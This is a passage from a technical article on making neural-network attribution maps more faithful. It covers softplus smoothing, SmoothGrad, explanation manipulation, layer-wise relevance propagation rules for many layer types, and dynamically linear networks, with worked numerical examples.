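Softplus also has a slope of 0.5 at zero, and its slope never changes faster than β/4 per unit of z. A larger β makes the bend sharper, and softplus approaches ReLU as β goes to infinity. When β is about 1.74, softplus has the same value at zero as ReLU smoothed with a Gaussian of unit width.

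Softplus is not homogeneous, because the width of its bend does not scale with the input. Replacing ReLU with softplus therefore removes the guarantee that Input×Gradient equals Integrated Gradients, even in a network without bias terms.

### Expected frequency

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure how grainy a map is with a quantity they call expected frequency. They first replace each gradient value by its rank within the map, so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate. A Fourier transform then splits the map into waves across its width and height. Broad patches correspond to low frequencies and pixel-to-pixel changes to high ones. If S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω, the expected frequency is the average

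EF = ∫ ω·S(ω) dω

and a lower value means a smoother map.

Differentiation amplifies a function's fast variations relative to its slow ones, because the derivative of sin(ωx) is ω·cos(ωx). The function x + 0.01·sin(100x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between 0 and 2. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes this amplification as one reason raw gradients look noisy.

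That example concerns how the output varies with a pixel's value, whereas expected frequency concerns how the gradient varies from one pixel to the next. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two with a theorem, treating the trained network as a weighted sum of similarities between the input and the training examples. For ReLU networks, this similarity behaves roughly like e^(−|d|), where d is the difference between the two images, and its derivative jumps from 1 to −1 at d = 0. Along a row of pixels, the input is brighter than a training image in some places and darker in others. The gradient jumps wherever the difference changes sign, and these jumps contain strong high frequencies. Blurring the ReLU rounds off the peak of the similarity function, which weakens those frequencies.

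The proof covers one training example, approximates the images by straight lines near a crossing, and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar values, which is not true at edges. It is more useful as an explanation of the mechanism than as a guarantee for a real network.

The experiments trained small convolutional networks, without skip connections or batch normalisation, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and Imagenette, at two resolutions (ten classes from ImageNet). With ten random seeds per dataset, expected frequency rose with β on average in all four cases, though individual runs varied considerably. Adding batch normalisation made the maps much grainier, and adding skip connections had a slight effect.

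A vision transformer gave the opposite result. Its gradient maps had an expected frequency of 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with the smoother GELU, although the theory predicts a lower value for GELU. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that a transformer's similarity function has a different shape. Since the transformer's other components mattered more than its activation function, the case for smoothing rests mainly on results from convolutional networks.

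### The cost in accuracy

ReLU networks learn faster than smoothed ones, so Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped every training run at a fixed validation accuracy (80% on Fashion-MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on Imagenette). This makes the comparison of the maps fair but hides any loss of accuracy. They also trained networks on Imagenette for about 200 epochs (passes through the data) without stopping at a fixed accuracy. In those runs, accuracy was lower for smaller β, and the relation between β and graininess was less clear. They published these accuracies only as a plot, and on their conference poster they mention a "corresponding accuracy drop" without giving its size.

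In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues trained one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with each activation function and measured how much its gradient maps changed when they added noise to the images. A correlation of 1 means the map stayed the same. The noise levels are percentages of the range of pixel values.

| Activation | Test accuracy | Correlation, 0.5% noise | Correlation, 2.5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
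| ReLU | 88.63% | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 88.84% | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 88.76% | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 86.80% | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Softplus, β = 0.5 | 85.36% | 0.93 | 0.67 |

Mild smoothing made the attribution maps a little more stable without any loss in points. The larger gains in stability came with a loss of 1.8 to 3.3 points. Each setting had only one network, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

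This loss occurs even though smoothing does not change the set of functions the network can represent. The softplus with β = 10 equals one tenth of the softplus with β = 1 at ten times the input. A network with β = 1 can therefore reproduce any network with β = 10 if its first-layer weights are ten times as large, its last-layer weights are a tenth as large, and its biases are adjusted to match. Dombrowski and colleagues prove this. They also show that trained weights end up about the same size for every β, so training does not find such solutions, and smoothing changes which functions it reaches.

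Large weights produce sums far from the bend, where softplus and ReLU are nearly equal, so the drop from replacing ReLU should depend on how large the weights can grow. The results fit this. When ReLU was replaced with softplus at β = 0.5, the drop was 1.2 points without weight decay (a training penalty that keeps weights small), 3.3 points with the moderate decay in the table, and 8.5 points with decay ten times as strong.

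### Smoothing the model or only the explanation

An engineer can also smooth only the calculation of the explanation, without changing the trained ReLU network. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average, so SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a different function, a surrogate model that averages the network's output over noisy copies of the input. For x + 0.01·sin(100x), noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 reduces the ripple to about 1% of its size, so SmoothGrad gives a slope close to 1 everywhere, even where the true slope is 0 or 2.

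Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, propose a version that takes less compute. They replace each ReLU with a softplus with β around 1 to compute the attribution, and keep the original network for predictions. They prove that, for a network with a single ReLU, the resulting attribution equals SmoothGrad with a particular bell-shaped noise. In deeper networks the two methods only produce similar-looking maps, but the replacement needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

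The swap also creates a surrogate. At x = 2, the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a value of 1 and a slope of 0. Replacing the ReLU with a softplus of β = 1 changes the value to 0.69 and the slope to 0.27. A non-zero score is arguably better here, but it does not describe how the original network responds near x = 2. If the network had used softplus during training, the prediction and the explanation would come from the same function.

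Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradients of the network f and the surrogate f̃, added up over the data:

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

Most explanation methods have no explicitly stated surrogate, so in practice the paper measures the absolute difference in expected frequency between the plain gradient map and the map the method produces. The table gives both quantities, on the paper's scale, for a small network on Imagenette with each activation function and for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

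| Method | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus, β = 0.9: frequency | Softplus: gap | ResNet-50: frequency | ResNet-50: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0.263 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 | 0.253 | 0.010 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 | 0.133 | 0.130 |

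Training with softplus roughly halved the expected frequency of the plain gradient, leaving little high-frequency content for SmoothGrad to remove. The softplus network's plain gradient was also smoother than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had by far the largest gap, which is unsurprising because its maps are so coarse.

The measured gap is a weak test of faithfulness. It compares two averages, so two maps that highlight different objects can have a gap of zero if they are equally grainy. Turning a map upside down would not change its score either. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage, but users mostly want to know where the attribution falls. Integrated Gradients has a gap of only 0.007 on the ReLU network, although most of the gradients it uses come from points far from the input.

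### Curvature and manipulated explanations

Abrupt changes in the gradient also allow someone to falsify an explanation. In their 2019 experiments, Dombrowski and colleagues altered an image x so that its attribution map h matched a target map of their choice while the output g stayed almost constant. They searched for the altered image x′ by minimising

‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ·‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where γ sets the weight of the second goal. They could make a photograph of a dog produce the map of a cat, with changes to the photograph that a person can hardly see. They tested six attribution methods on VGG-16, including Integrated Gradients and LRP, with 100 images for each. The predicted class never changed, and the attack also worked on three other architectures.

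All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. A ReLU network's surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature is infinite. For a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the gradient's direction changes by at most β·C·d, where d is the distance along the surface and C depends on the weights. Halving β halves this bound if the weights stay the same.

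Smoothing only the explanation was enough to recover a map close to the original from a manipulated image. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly, but that attack was much less successful.

The 2020 results suggest that other ways of reducing curvature can work as well as training with softplus, or better. With weight decay ten times stronger, the plain ReLU network had a correlation of 0.62 at 2.5% noise and an accuracy of 86.10%, close to the 0.63 and 86.80% of the softplus network with β = 1. Penalizing curvature directly in a softplus network with β = 10 and no weight decay raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.84, while accuracy went from 85.61% to 85.56%. This penalty needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so the main benefit of a mildly smooth activation function may be that it makes the penalty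 possible.

### Adversarially robust networks

Adversarial training can also produce cleaner gradients without changing the architecture. It trains a network on images with small perturbations chosen to cause mistakes, until such perturbations rarely change the predicted class. The gradient maps of these robust networks tend to be sharper and more concentrated on the object.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, relate the quality of gradient attributions to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. In a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so it points along the shortest path to a different prediction. In a ReLU network, the nearest part of the boundary often lies in a different linear region from the input, and the gradient at the input may not be perpendicular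 to any part of the boundary. Wang and colleagues prove that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the gradient at the input differs from the gradient at the nearest boundary point by at most λ times the distance to that point.

On ImageNet, the average distance between those two gradients was 8.48 for an ordinary network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three robust ones. Part of the drop may be due only to robust networks having smaller gradients, because Wang and colleagues did not scale the vectors to equal length. Closer agreement with the boundary was only partly associated with better localisation. The correlations were 0.40 and 0.46 on two measures of how well the map matched the object's box, but −0.19 and 0.07 on two others.

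### Whether smoother maps are better maps

A smoother map may simply be more pleasant to look at. People prefer simple pictures, and a uniformly grey map would have the lowest expected frequency. SmoothGrad's maps are smooth but score low in deletion tests, which a later section covers. The study of spectral properties also found that these maps can contradict one another when the user changes only the amount of noise.

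Mehrpanah and colleagues largely accept this criticism of smoothing after training. They think the grain in a ReLU network's gradient reflects the network's reliance on fine detail rather than noise, and that a filter hides this from the user. They reply that a network trained with a smooth activation function has a smooth plain gradient without any filter, so its explanation gap is zero and the smoothness is a property of the model.

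The reply is correct but incomplete. The gap of the plain gradient is zero by definition for every network, including the ReLU network with the grainy map. A zero gap guarantees that the map shows the network's true gradient, but not that the gradient identifies the features that produced the output. A gradient can miss those features completely, as the flat function showed. Mehrpanah and colleagues ran no deletion or localisation tests on their smoothed networks. They object that the results of deletion tests depend on the baseline and the order of removal, which is true but doesn't settle whether the gradients of the smoothed networks identify the right features.

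A better argument that smoothing is more than cosmetic is that lower curvature keeps the gradient accurate for larger changes to the input. If the curvature of f is at most H, using the gradient to predict the effect of changing the input by δ gives an error of at most ½·H·‖δ‖². In Dombrowski and colleagues' 2020 experiments with moderate weight decay, the average curvature was 92 at β = 10, 28 at β = 1 and 17 at β = 0.5. They tested these networks for stability under noise but did not measure how well the gradients predicted the effect of changing or removing pixels.

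## Layer types and relevance propagation

Removing biases and smoothing activation functions both change the network so that its gradient becomes a better attribution. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead changes the backward pass, without changing the network. It needs a rule for each layer to send relevance back, and these rules can keep noise in the raw gradient from reaching the input. Several common layers have no obvious rule, so an engineer who wants to use LRP without trouble has to restrict the types of layer in the network.

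### The propagation rules

Let neuron k have relevance Rₖ and receive the contributions zᵢₖ = aᵢwᵢₖ, and let a superscript + or − keep only the positive or negative part of a number. The four main rules send these shares to neuron i:

- LRP-0: Rₖ · zᵢₖ / Σₕ zₕₖ
- LRP-ε: Rₖ · zᵢₖ / (Σₕ zₕₖ ± ε), where ε takes the sign of the sum
- LRP-γ: Rₖ · aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) / Σₕ aₕ(wₕₖ + γwₕₖ⁺)
- LRP-αβ: Rₖ · (α·zᵢₖ⁺/Σₕ zₕₖ⁺ − β·zᵢₖ⁻/Σₕ zₕₖ⁻), with α − β = 1

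LRP-0 is the basic rule from the first section. The ε rule makes the denominator larger, which absorbs some relevance and shrinks the shares of neurons whose contributions nearly cancel. The γ rule increases the influence of positive weights, and the αβ rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. As γ goes to infinity, the γ rule approaches the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which excludes negative contributions.

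A small network without biases shows the differences. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂),  y = 2h₁ − h₂

At the input (2, 1), h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1 and y = 5. Under LRP-0, the relevance of h₁ is its contribution to the output, 6, and the relevance of h₂ is −1. Neuron h₁ receives 4 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so its relevance splits into 8 and −2. Neuron h₂ receives −2 from x₁ and 3 from x₂, so its relevance splits into 2 and −3. The input scores are therefore 8 + 2 = 10 for x₁ and −2 − 3 = −5 for x₂.

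| Rule | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −1 | 5 | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 5 | −0.83 | 4.17 | 5.83 | −2.50 | 3.33 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 5.45 | −0.45 | 5 | 6.46 | −1.46 | 5 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 10 | −5 | 5 | 25 | −20 | 5 |

Every rule except ε conserves the total of 5 at each layer, yet the scores for x₂ range from 0 to −20, so conservation isn't enough to pick a rule. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 5 to 8, which means x₂ lowers the output, but the rule with β = 0 gives it a score of 0. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 8, to −3.

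The last row also shows how scores can grow as they propagate backward. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) proves limits on this growth. For an n-layer network with output relevance scaled to 1, the gap between the largest and smallest possible score is at most 2ⁿ⁻¹(1 + 2β)(1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹ when β is positive, and at most 1 when β = 0. In the example with β = 1, the limit is 12 and the actual gap is 9. With 16 layers and the same β, the limit exceeds three billion, so it is informative mainly for β = 0.

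These limits do not depend on the size of the weights, unlike the corresponding limit for gradients. Binder and colleagues count this as robustness and use it to explain why LRP maps change little in tests that replace trained weights with random ones. But the small change could also be a flaw, since a map meant to explain the trained weights should change when those weights are randomized.

### Layers that fit the rules

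The rules require a layer in which each neuron adds up contributions and then applies a simple activation function. Dense layers and convolutions, which share weights across positions, both do this. An active ReLU outputs its sum unchanged, so relevance can pass back unchanged. An inactive ReLU outputs zero and has no relevance to distribute. Average pooling also fits, because it is a weighted sum with equal positive weights. Maximum pooling outputs its largest input, so all the relevance goes to the neuron that supplied it.

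Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a more formal reason, called deep Taylor decomposition. Assume that a neuron's relevance is its output times a constant cₖ. While the neuron is active, its relevance is then linear in its inputs, and a first-order Taylor expansion around any other point ã where the neuron is active has no error:

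Rₖ = R̃ₖ + Σᵢ (aᵢ − ãᵢ)·wᵢₖ·cₖ

The terms of the sum are the shares, and R̃ₖ is the relevance at the point ã. If ã = δa, a scaled-down version of the inputs, each share is (1 − δ)·aᵢwᵢₖcₖ. Letting δ go to zero gives LRP-0. For a neuron with output zₖ and no bias, δ = ε/(zₖ + ε) gives the ε rule, and R̃ₖ equals the relevance that the rule absorbs. The γ rule corresponds to another choice of ã.

The derivation replaces one expansion of the whole network, which works badly for deep networks, with many small, exact ones. Its weak point is the assumption that cₖ is constant, which holds only at the output. In lower layers, cₖ depends on the activations, though Samek and colleagues argue that the dependence is weak.

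### Choosing a rule for each layer

Early applications of LRP used one rule for the whole network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer et al., 2019) explains why practitioners stopped doing this. Using LRP-0 in every layer of a ReLU network is identical to Input×Gradient, so it produces the same grainy maps. Using the αβ rule in every layer gives clean maps, but they hardly depend on the class. In a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat, for example, it marked much the same areas for either animal.

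Practitioners now usually combine several rules in a composite. The ε rule handles the dense layers near the output, and the αβ or γ rule handles the convolutions. The first layer gets a special rule, such as one that accounts for the permitted range of pixel values or one that spreads relevance evenly over a neuron's inputs. Kohlbrenner and colleagues first confirmed that their networks rely mostly on the object, by blanking out either the object or the background. They then tested composites on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and about 10,000 from Pascal VOC, measuring the share of positive relevance inside the object's box. They concluded that composites locate objects and separate classes better than a single rule does.

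Biases require another choice. If the bias gets its own share of the relevance, as Samek and colleagues have it, the features' scores no longer sum to the output. Leaving the bias out of the denominator restores the sum but can make the scores very large. For example, suppose a neuron has contributions of 1 and −0.99, a bias of 2, and a relevance equal to its output of 2.01. If the bias gets a share, the two inputs receive 1 and −0.99. If it doesn't, the denominator is 0.01 and they receive 201 and about −199. A network without bias terms avoids this choice, and under LRP-0 a neuron whose contributions nearly cancel then has correspondingly little relevance to distribute.

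In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) use LRP-0 without the bias and identify small denominators as its main drawback. Their alternative sends back Rₖ·zᵢₖ/Mₖ, where Mₖ is the number of inputs to neuron k. It has no parameters to tune and no small denominators in dense or convolutional layers, but it conserves relevance only up to a factor. It also changes the balance between features, because strongly active neurons gain weight at each layer. In the example network, it gives 32.5 and −11.25, a ratio of about −2.9, compared with −2 for LRP-0.

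### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is the easiest of the awkward layers to repair. After training, its mean μ, standard deviation σ, scale s and shift t are fixed numbers. Together with a preceding linear layer that has weights wᵢ and bias b, it computes

Σᵢ (s·wᵢ/σ)·aᵢ + s(b − μ)/σ + t

Merging batch normalisation into a neighbouring linear layer gives a single linear layer with new weights and a new bias. An engineer can therefore train with batch normalisation, merge it afterwards and apply LRP to the merged network. Merging doesn't change the function, so accuracy stays the same. The earlier section's condition for exact Input×Gradient was much stricter, since it also ruled out the constant that merging leaves.

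Merging batch normalisation into a convolution is a convention, however. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, point out that one can also treat batch normalisation as a separate convolution of width one, and that some LRP rules then distribute relevance differently.

### Local renormalisation

Older image classifiers such as AlexNet divide each neuron's output by a quantity that grows with the activity of its neighbours:

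yₖ = xₖ / (1 + b·Σᵢ xᵢ²)ᶜ

The neighbours reduce yₖ by division and contribute nothing that one could add up. The simplest repair ignores them and sends all the relevance to neuron k. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, use a Taylor expansion instead:

yₖ ≈ xₖ/(1 + b·xₖ²)ᶜ − 2bc·Σⱼ≠ₖ xₖxⱼ² / (1 + b·Σᵢ xᵢ²)ᶜ⁺¹

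The first term belongs to neuron k, and each term of the sum belongs to one neighbour. If b = c = 1 and neuron k has one neighbour, with both neurons at the value 1, the terms are 0.5 and −0.22. Scaled to add up to 1, the shares are 1.8 for neuron k and −0.8 for the neighbour, which suppresses it. The approximation is rough, since the terms sum to 0.28 and the true output is 0.33.

Binder and colleagues tested both repairs by replacing pixels with random colours, highest scores first, and measuring the area under the class score curve, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the expansion reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47 with the ε rule and from 56.13 to 53.82 with the αβ rule. On ImageNet, it reduced the area by 35.84 at ε = 1 and by 26.84 at ε = 0.01, but increased it by 8.47 at ε = 100 and made little difference with the αβ rule. Results on a collection of photographs of places were similar.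 The expansion is therefore worth using with a small ε, but users of the αβ rule can skip it.

### Skip connections

A skip connection computes the sum F(x) + x, so the relevance propagation rules apply. But LRP-0 divides by this sum, which can be close to zero when the two terms have opposite signs. If the terms are 3 and −2.9 and the relevance to distribute is 1, LRP-0 assigns them 30 and −29. Nyiri and Gibaru could not remove this division from their own method, which otherwise has no small denominators.

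Networks with skip connections can also feed negative numbers into a layer, which the original γ rule was not designed to handle. The rule boosts positive weights, but a positive weight makes a negative contribution when its input is negative. Rao and colleagues therefore used a generalised version for their residual networks. The αβ rule has a similar weakness. According to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, it assumes positive outputs, and a negative output can reverse the sign of all the relevance in the layers below.

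### Products and gates

Some networks multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. An LSTM, for example, reads a sequence step by step and multiplies its memory by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much to keep. If a signal of 4 passes through a gate of 0.5, the output is 2. Input×Gradient attributes 2 to the signal and 2 to the gate, so it counts the output twice, as it did for x₁·x₂.

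One repair for the product of a gate and a signal treats the gate as a constant and assigns all the relevance to the signal, so the features that set the gate get no credit for it. The other repair assigns half to each factor, which agrees with the Shapley value for a product of two factors and a zero baseline. With three factors, the equal split depends on how the programmer grouped the factors. Computing (ab)c assigns half of the relevance to c and a quarter each to a and b, while a(bc) assigns half to a and a quarter each to b and c. Shapley values would assign a third to each factor.

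### Softmax attention

Attention contains both a softmax, which produces the attention weights, and a product of those weights with the vectors at the other positions. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) was an early adaptation of LRP to the transformer. It used LRP to score attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, but did not propagate relevance further back to the input words.

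Later work offers both repairs for the product, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares a method of each kind. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so no relevance passes through them and the softmax needs no rule. A word then gets no credit for redirecting attention to another word, the same limitation as in Golden's frozen language models. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, splits the relevance between the weights and the vectors, so it needs a rule for the softmax.

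The softmax rule follows from the derivatives, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows. For a softmax with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, the derivative of sⱼ with respect to xᵢ is sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) if i = j and −sᵢsⱼ otherwise. Write the relevance of each output as its value times its gradient, apply the chain rule, and collect terms:

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · ( R(sᵢ) − sᵢ·Σⱼ R(sⱼ) )

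The inputs (1, 0) give the outputs 0.73 and 0.27. If the relevance of the outputs is (0.5, 0), the rule returns (0.13, 0). The constant term of the linear approximation absorbs most of the 0.5, much as a bias does elsewhere. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) omits this term on the grounds that it carries no information specific to the input. That is doubtful, because the term changes with the input.

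The rule can also change the scores when the output stays the same. Adding 10 to both inputs leaves the softmax unchanged, but the scores become 1.48 and −1.34. Each score is now far larger in magnitude, although their sum is still 0.13.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows that one can compute AttnLRP as Input×Gradient after modifying the product, normalisation and activation layers, while leaving all linear layers unchanged. AttnLRP therefore needs only one forward and one backward pass.

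Researchers are still adding rules for transformers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing versions neglect the relevance of a word's position, which a transformer receives along with the word. The 2026 work on hallucinations applies the AttnLRP rules to models that process both images and text, and uses the scores to help reduce false statements as the model generates its answer.

### Layer normalisation

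Layer normalisation removes the scale of its input, and with only two values it removes everything except their order. The values 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become 1 and −1, as does any other pair with the larger value first. The gradient is therefore zero, and Input×Gradient assigns both features zero relevance.

The standard fix is to hold the divisor constant. The first output is then (x₁ − x₂)/2 divided by 1, so the layer is linear, and the contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 sum to the output. These scores are more useful than zeros, but they wrongly imply that raising x₁ slightly would raise the output. A larger layer does respond to small changes, but holding its divisor constant still changes how it responds. Merging cannot remove this divisor because, unlike the one in batch normalisation, it depends on the input.

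### State-space layers

A state-space layer processes a sequence by updating a hidden state h at each step t:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,  yₜ = Cₜhₜ

A state-space layer with fixed matrices A, B and C is linear in its inputs, so LRP works without changes. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, computes the matrices from the current input, so each multiplication involves two quantities that depend on the input. Treating the matrices as constants makes the layer linear again, but the scores then leave out the input's effect on the matrices. Suppose the state starts at zero, the inputs are 4 and 2, and the second step halves the state before adding its own input. The final state is 0.5·4 + 2 = 4, so each input gets a score of 2. If the second input caused the halving, its score does not show that it also removed 2 from the state.

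MambaLRP extends relevance propagation to Mamba networks. Binder and colleagues wrote in 2025 that LRP-based methods have consistently given highly faithful explanations for convolutional networks, transformers and Mamba networks. They added that the γ rule has recently done so for transformers and Mamba networks, but that researchers do not yet understand well why the rule works. Faithfulness tests can show that a repair is useful, but they do not settle which quantities to hold constant, because different choices give different scores for the same output.

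### Equivalent networks with different scores

LRP's dependence on the layers means that two networks computing the same function can receive different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give this example:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )
g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The inner expressions differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both outputs are zero. At (3, 1) both networks output 1. If the biases receive no relevance, LRP-0 on f divides this output in proportion to the contributions 3 and −1, which gives (1.5, −0.5). On g, the contributions are 2 and −1, so the result is (2, −1).

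If the biases also get a share of the relevance, LRP-0 gives (3, −1) for both networks, because it is then the same as Input×Gradient and the gradient depends only on the function. The γ rule gives different results even then. With γ = 1, it gives (1.5, −0.25) on f and (1.6, −0.33) on g. The rules that make LRP maps cleaner than gradients thus also make them depend on how the network is written.

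The differences in this example are small, but Rao and colleagues show that they can be extreme. They put four photographs in a grid and gave each its own classification head, so that the other three could not affect its score. They then inserted a layer with two extra neurons. One adds up the activity of the three irrelevant photographs, and the other computes the same sum with a negative sign. Their contributions cancel exactly, but a rule that ignores negative contributions counts only the first. If the relevant neurons contribute 1 and the extra pair contributes 99 and −99, the irrelevant photographs get 99% of the relevance. On a VGG19 network, adding this layer moved nearly all the attribution to regions with no influence on the output.

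Samek and colleagues, three of whom helped to invent LRP, accept its reliance on the network's structure in return for its advantages. LRP needs no sampling, takes about as much computation as one backward pass, and avoids the noise of gradients in deep networks because it solves an easy problem at each layer. This is a good argument for using the structure, but it does not establish which of two equivalent structures is the right one. Merging batch normalisation partly addresses this by bringing many networks into one standard form of linear layers, ReLUs and pooling, but it would not remove Rao and colleagues' extra neurons. Their construction is deliberate and does not show how often training produces anything similar. It is therefore stronger evidence against using LRP to audit a network from an untrusted supplier than against using it on one's own network.

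### Localisation across rules and architectures

Rao and colleagues also measured how well LRP locates objects when applied to ordinary networks. They built two-by-two grids from ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and computed the share of positive attribution that fell on the photograph of the chosen class. A random map scores 0.25 and a perfect map scores 1. They collected 2,000 attributions per method and tested seven convolutional networks.

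With the ε rule in the dense layers and only positive contributions in the convolutions, LRP did better than every other method Rao and colleagues tried. It scored highly even at the level of single pixels, where Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients put almost as much positive attribution outside the right photograph as inside it. But the result depended heavily on the rule. When they varied γ from 0 to infinity on VGG19 and ResNet-152, LRP located objects poorly with values up to 0.01, particularly at the pixel level, but did well on both networks with 0.1, 0.25 and infinity.

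They explain this by the signs of the contributions. Near the output, even simple methods locate the object well. A large γ suppresses negative contributions in the layers below, so relevance that starts positive stays positive down to the pixels. The pixel map then largely reproduces the localisation of the last layers and leaves out whatever the lower layers computed by subtraction. A high score on this test is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness to the whole network than it seems. Ignoring negative contributions caused the same problem in the example network, where x₂ received a score of zero.

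Architecture mattered more for Input×Gradient than for LRP with a large γ. Blurring the Input×Gradient map greatly improved its localisation on VGG19, which has no batch normalisation, but did not help on residual networks. With blurring, the rank correlation between the localisation scores of Input×Gradient and Grad-CAM rose from 0.20 to 0.44 on VGG19, but only from 0.10 to 0.18 on ResNet-152. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation was the cause, because it centres a layer's inputs around zero. The sign of a contribution then means little, and much of the evidence moves into the biases. They tested this on a VGG19 with batch normalisation and again found no systematic improvement from blurring. Merging would not help, since it keeps the biases.

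### What an engineer saves with supported layers

A network built from dense layers, convolutions, ReLUs, pooling and batch normalisation that can be merged into an adjacent layer needs no new propagation code. Libraries such as Zennit and iNNvestigate already implement the rules for these layers, and Samek and colleagues report computing hundreds of explanations per second on a graphics processor. Every product, softmax or layer normalisation requires a modified backward pass, and someone has to decide what to hold constant and document the choice.

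Using only layers that LRP supports also makes errors easier to find. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 scores must equal Input×Gradient when biases receive a share of the relevance, so comparing the two directly tests the code. In a network without biases, the LRP-0 and γ rules must also preserve total relevance at every layer, so any loss points to a bug. In a transformer, the softmax rule may cause such a loss by design.

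Tuning becomes simpler, but the engineer still has to choose ε, γ and a rule for the first layer. The change in localisation between γ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1 shows how much the result can depend on one number. It is sensible to compute the maps for several values and distrust any conclusion that holds for only one of them. If others will rely on the scores, the rules and the exact form of the merged network should be documented along with the weights.

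The loss in accuracy depends on which layers are removed. Merging batch normalisation does not reduce accuracy. Removing skip connections probably does. Among the ordinary networks that Hesse and colleagues trained, VGG16 was about two points less accurate than ResNet-50, though the two also differ in depth and many other ways. For language tasks, excluding attention and layer normalisation would mean giving up the transformer, so it is usually more practical to keep the architecture and accept the approximations in its propagation rules.

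## Networks that reduce to one linear map for each input

Relevance propagation requires a convention for every layer that does more than add up contributions. If every layer multiplies its input by a matrix, no convention is necessary, because the contributions follow from the multiplication. The matrices can change with the input, so the network can still be nonlinear.

### Dynamic linearity

Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, call a function dynamically linear if f(x) = W(x)·x, where the matrix W(x) depends only on the input and the learned parameters. Suppose one layer computes a = W₁(x)·x and the next computes y = W₂(a)·a. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

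y = W₂(a)·W₁(x)·x = W(x)·x

Each further layer adds another matrix to the product. The product is exact because each matrix contains the values that its layer used on this input. Feature i contributes W(x)ⱼᵢ·xᵢ to output j, and these contributions sum exactly to the output. Computing all the contributions to one output takes one forward pass and one backward pass, with each layer's matrix held constant.

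A ReLU network without biases is already dynamically linear: W(x) is the gradient, and the contributions are the Input×Gradient scores. But its weights need not resemble anything in the image. Suppose an object of brightness s appears only in pixel 1, while a background of brightness d covers both pixels, so x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. The weights (1, −1) recover s exactly, but they give pixel 2 a negative weight even though the object does not appear there.

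### CoDA networks

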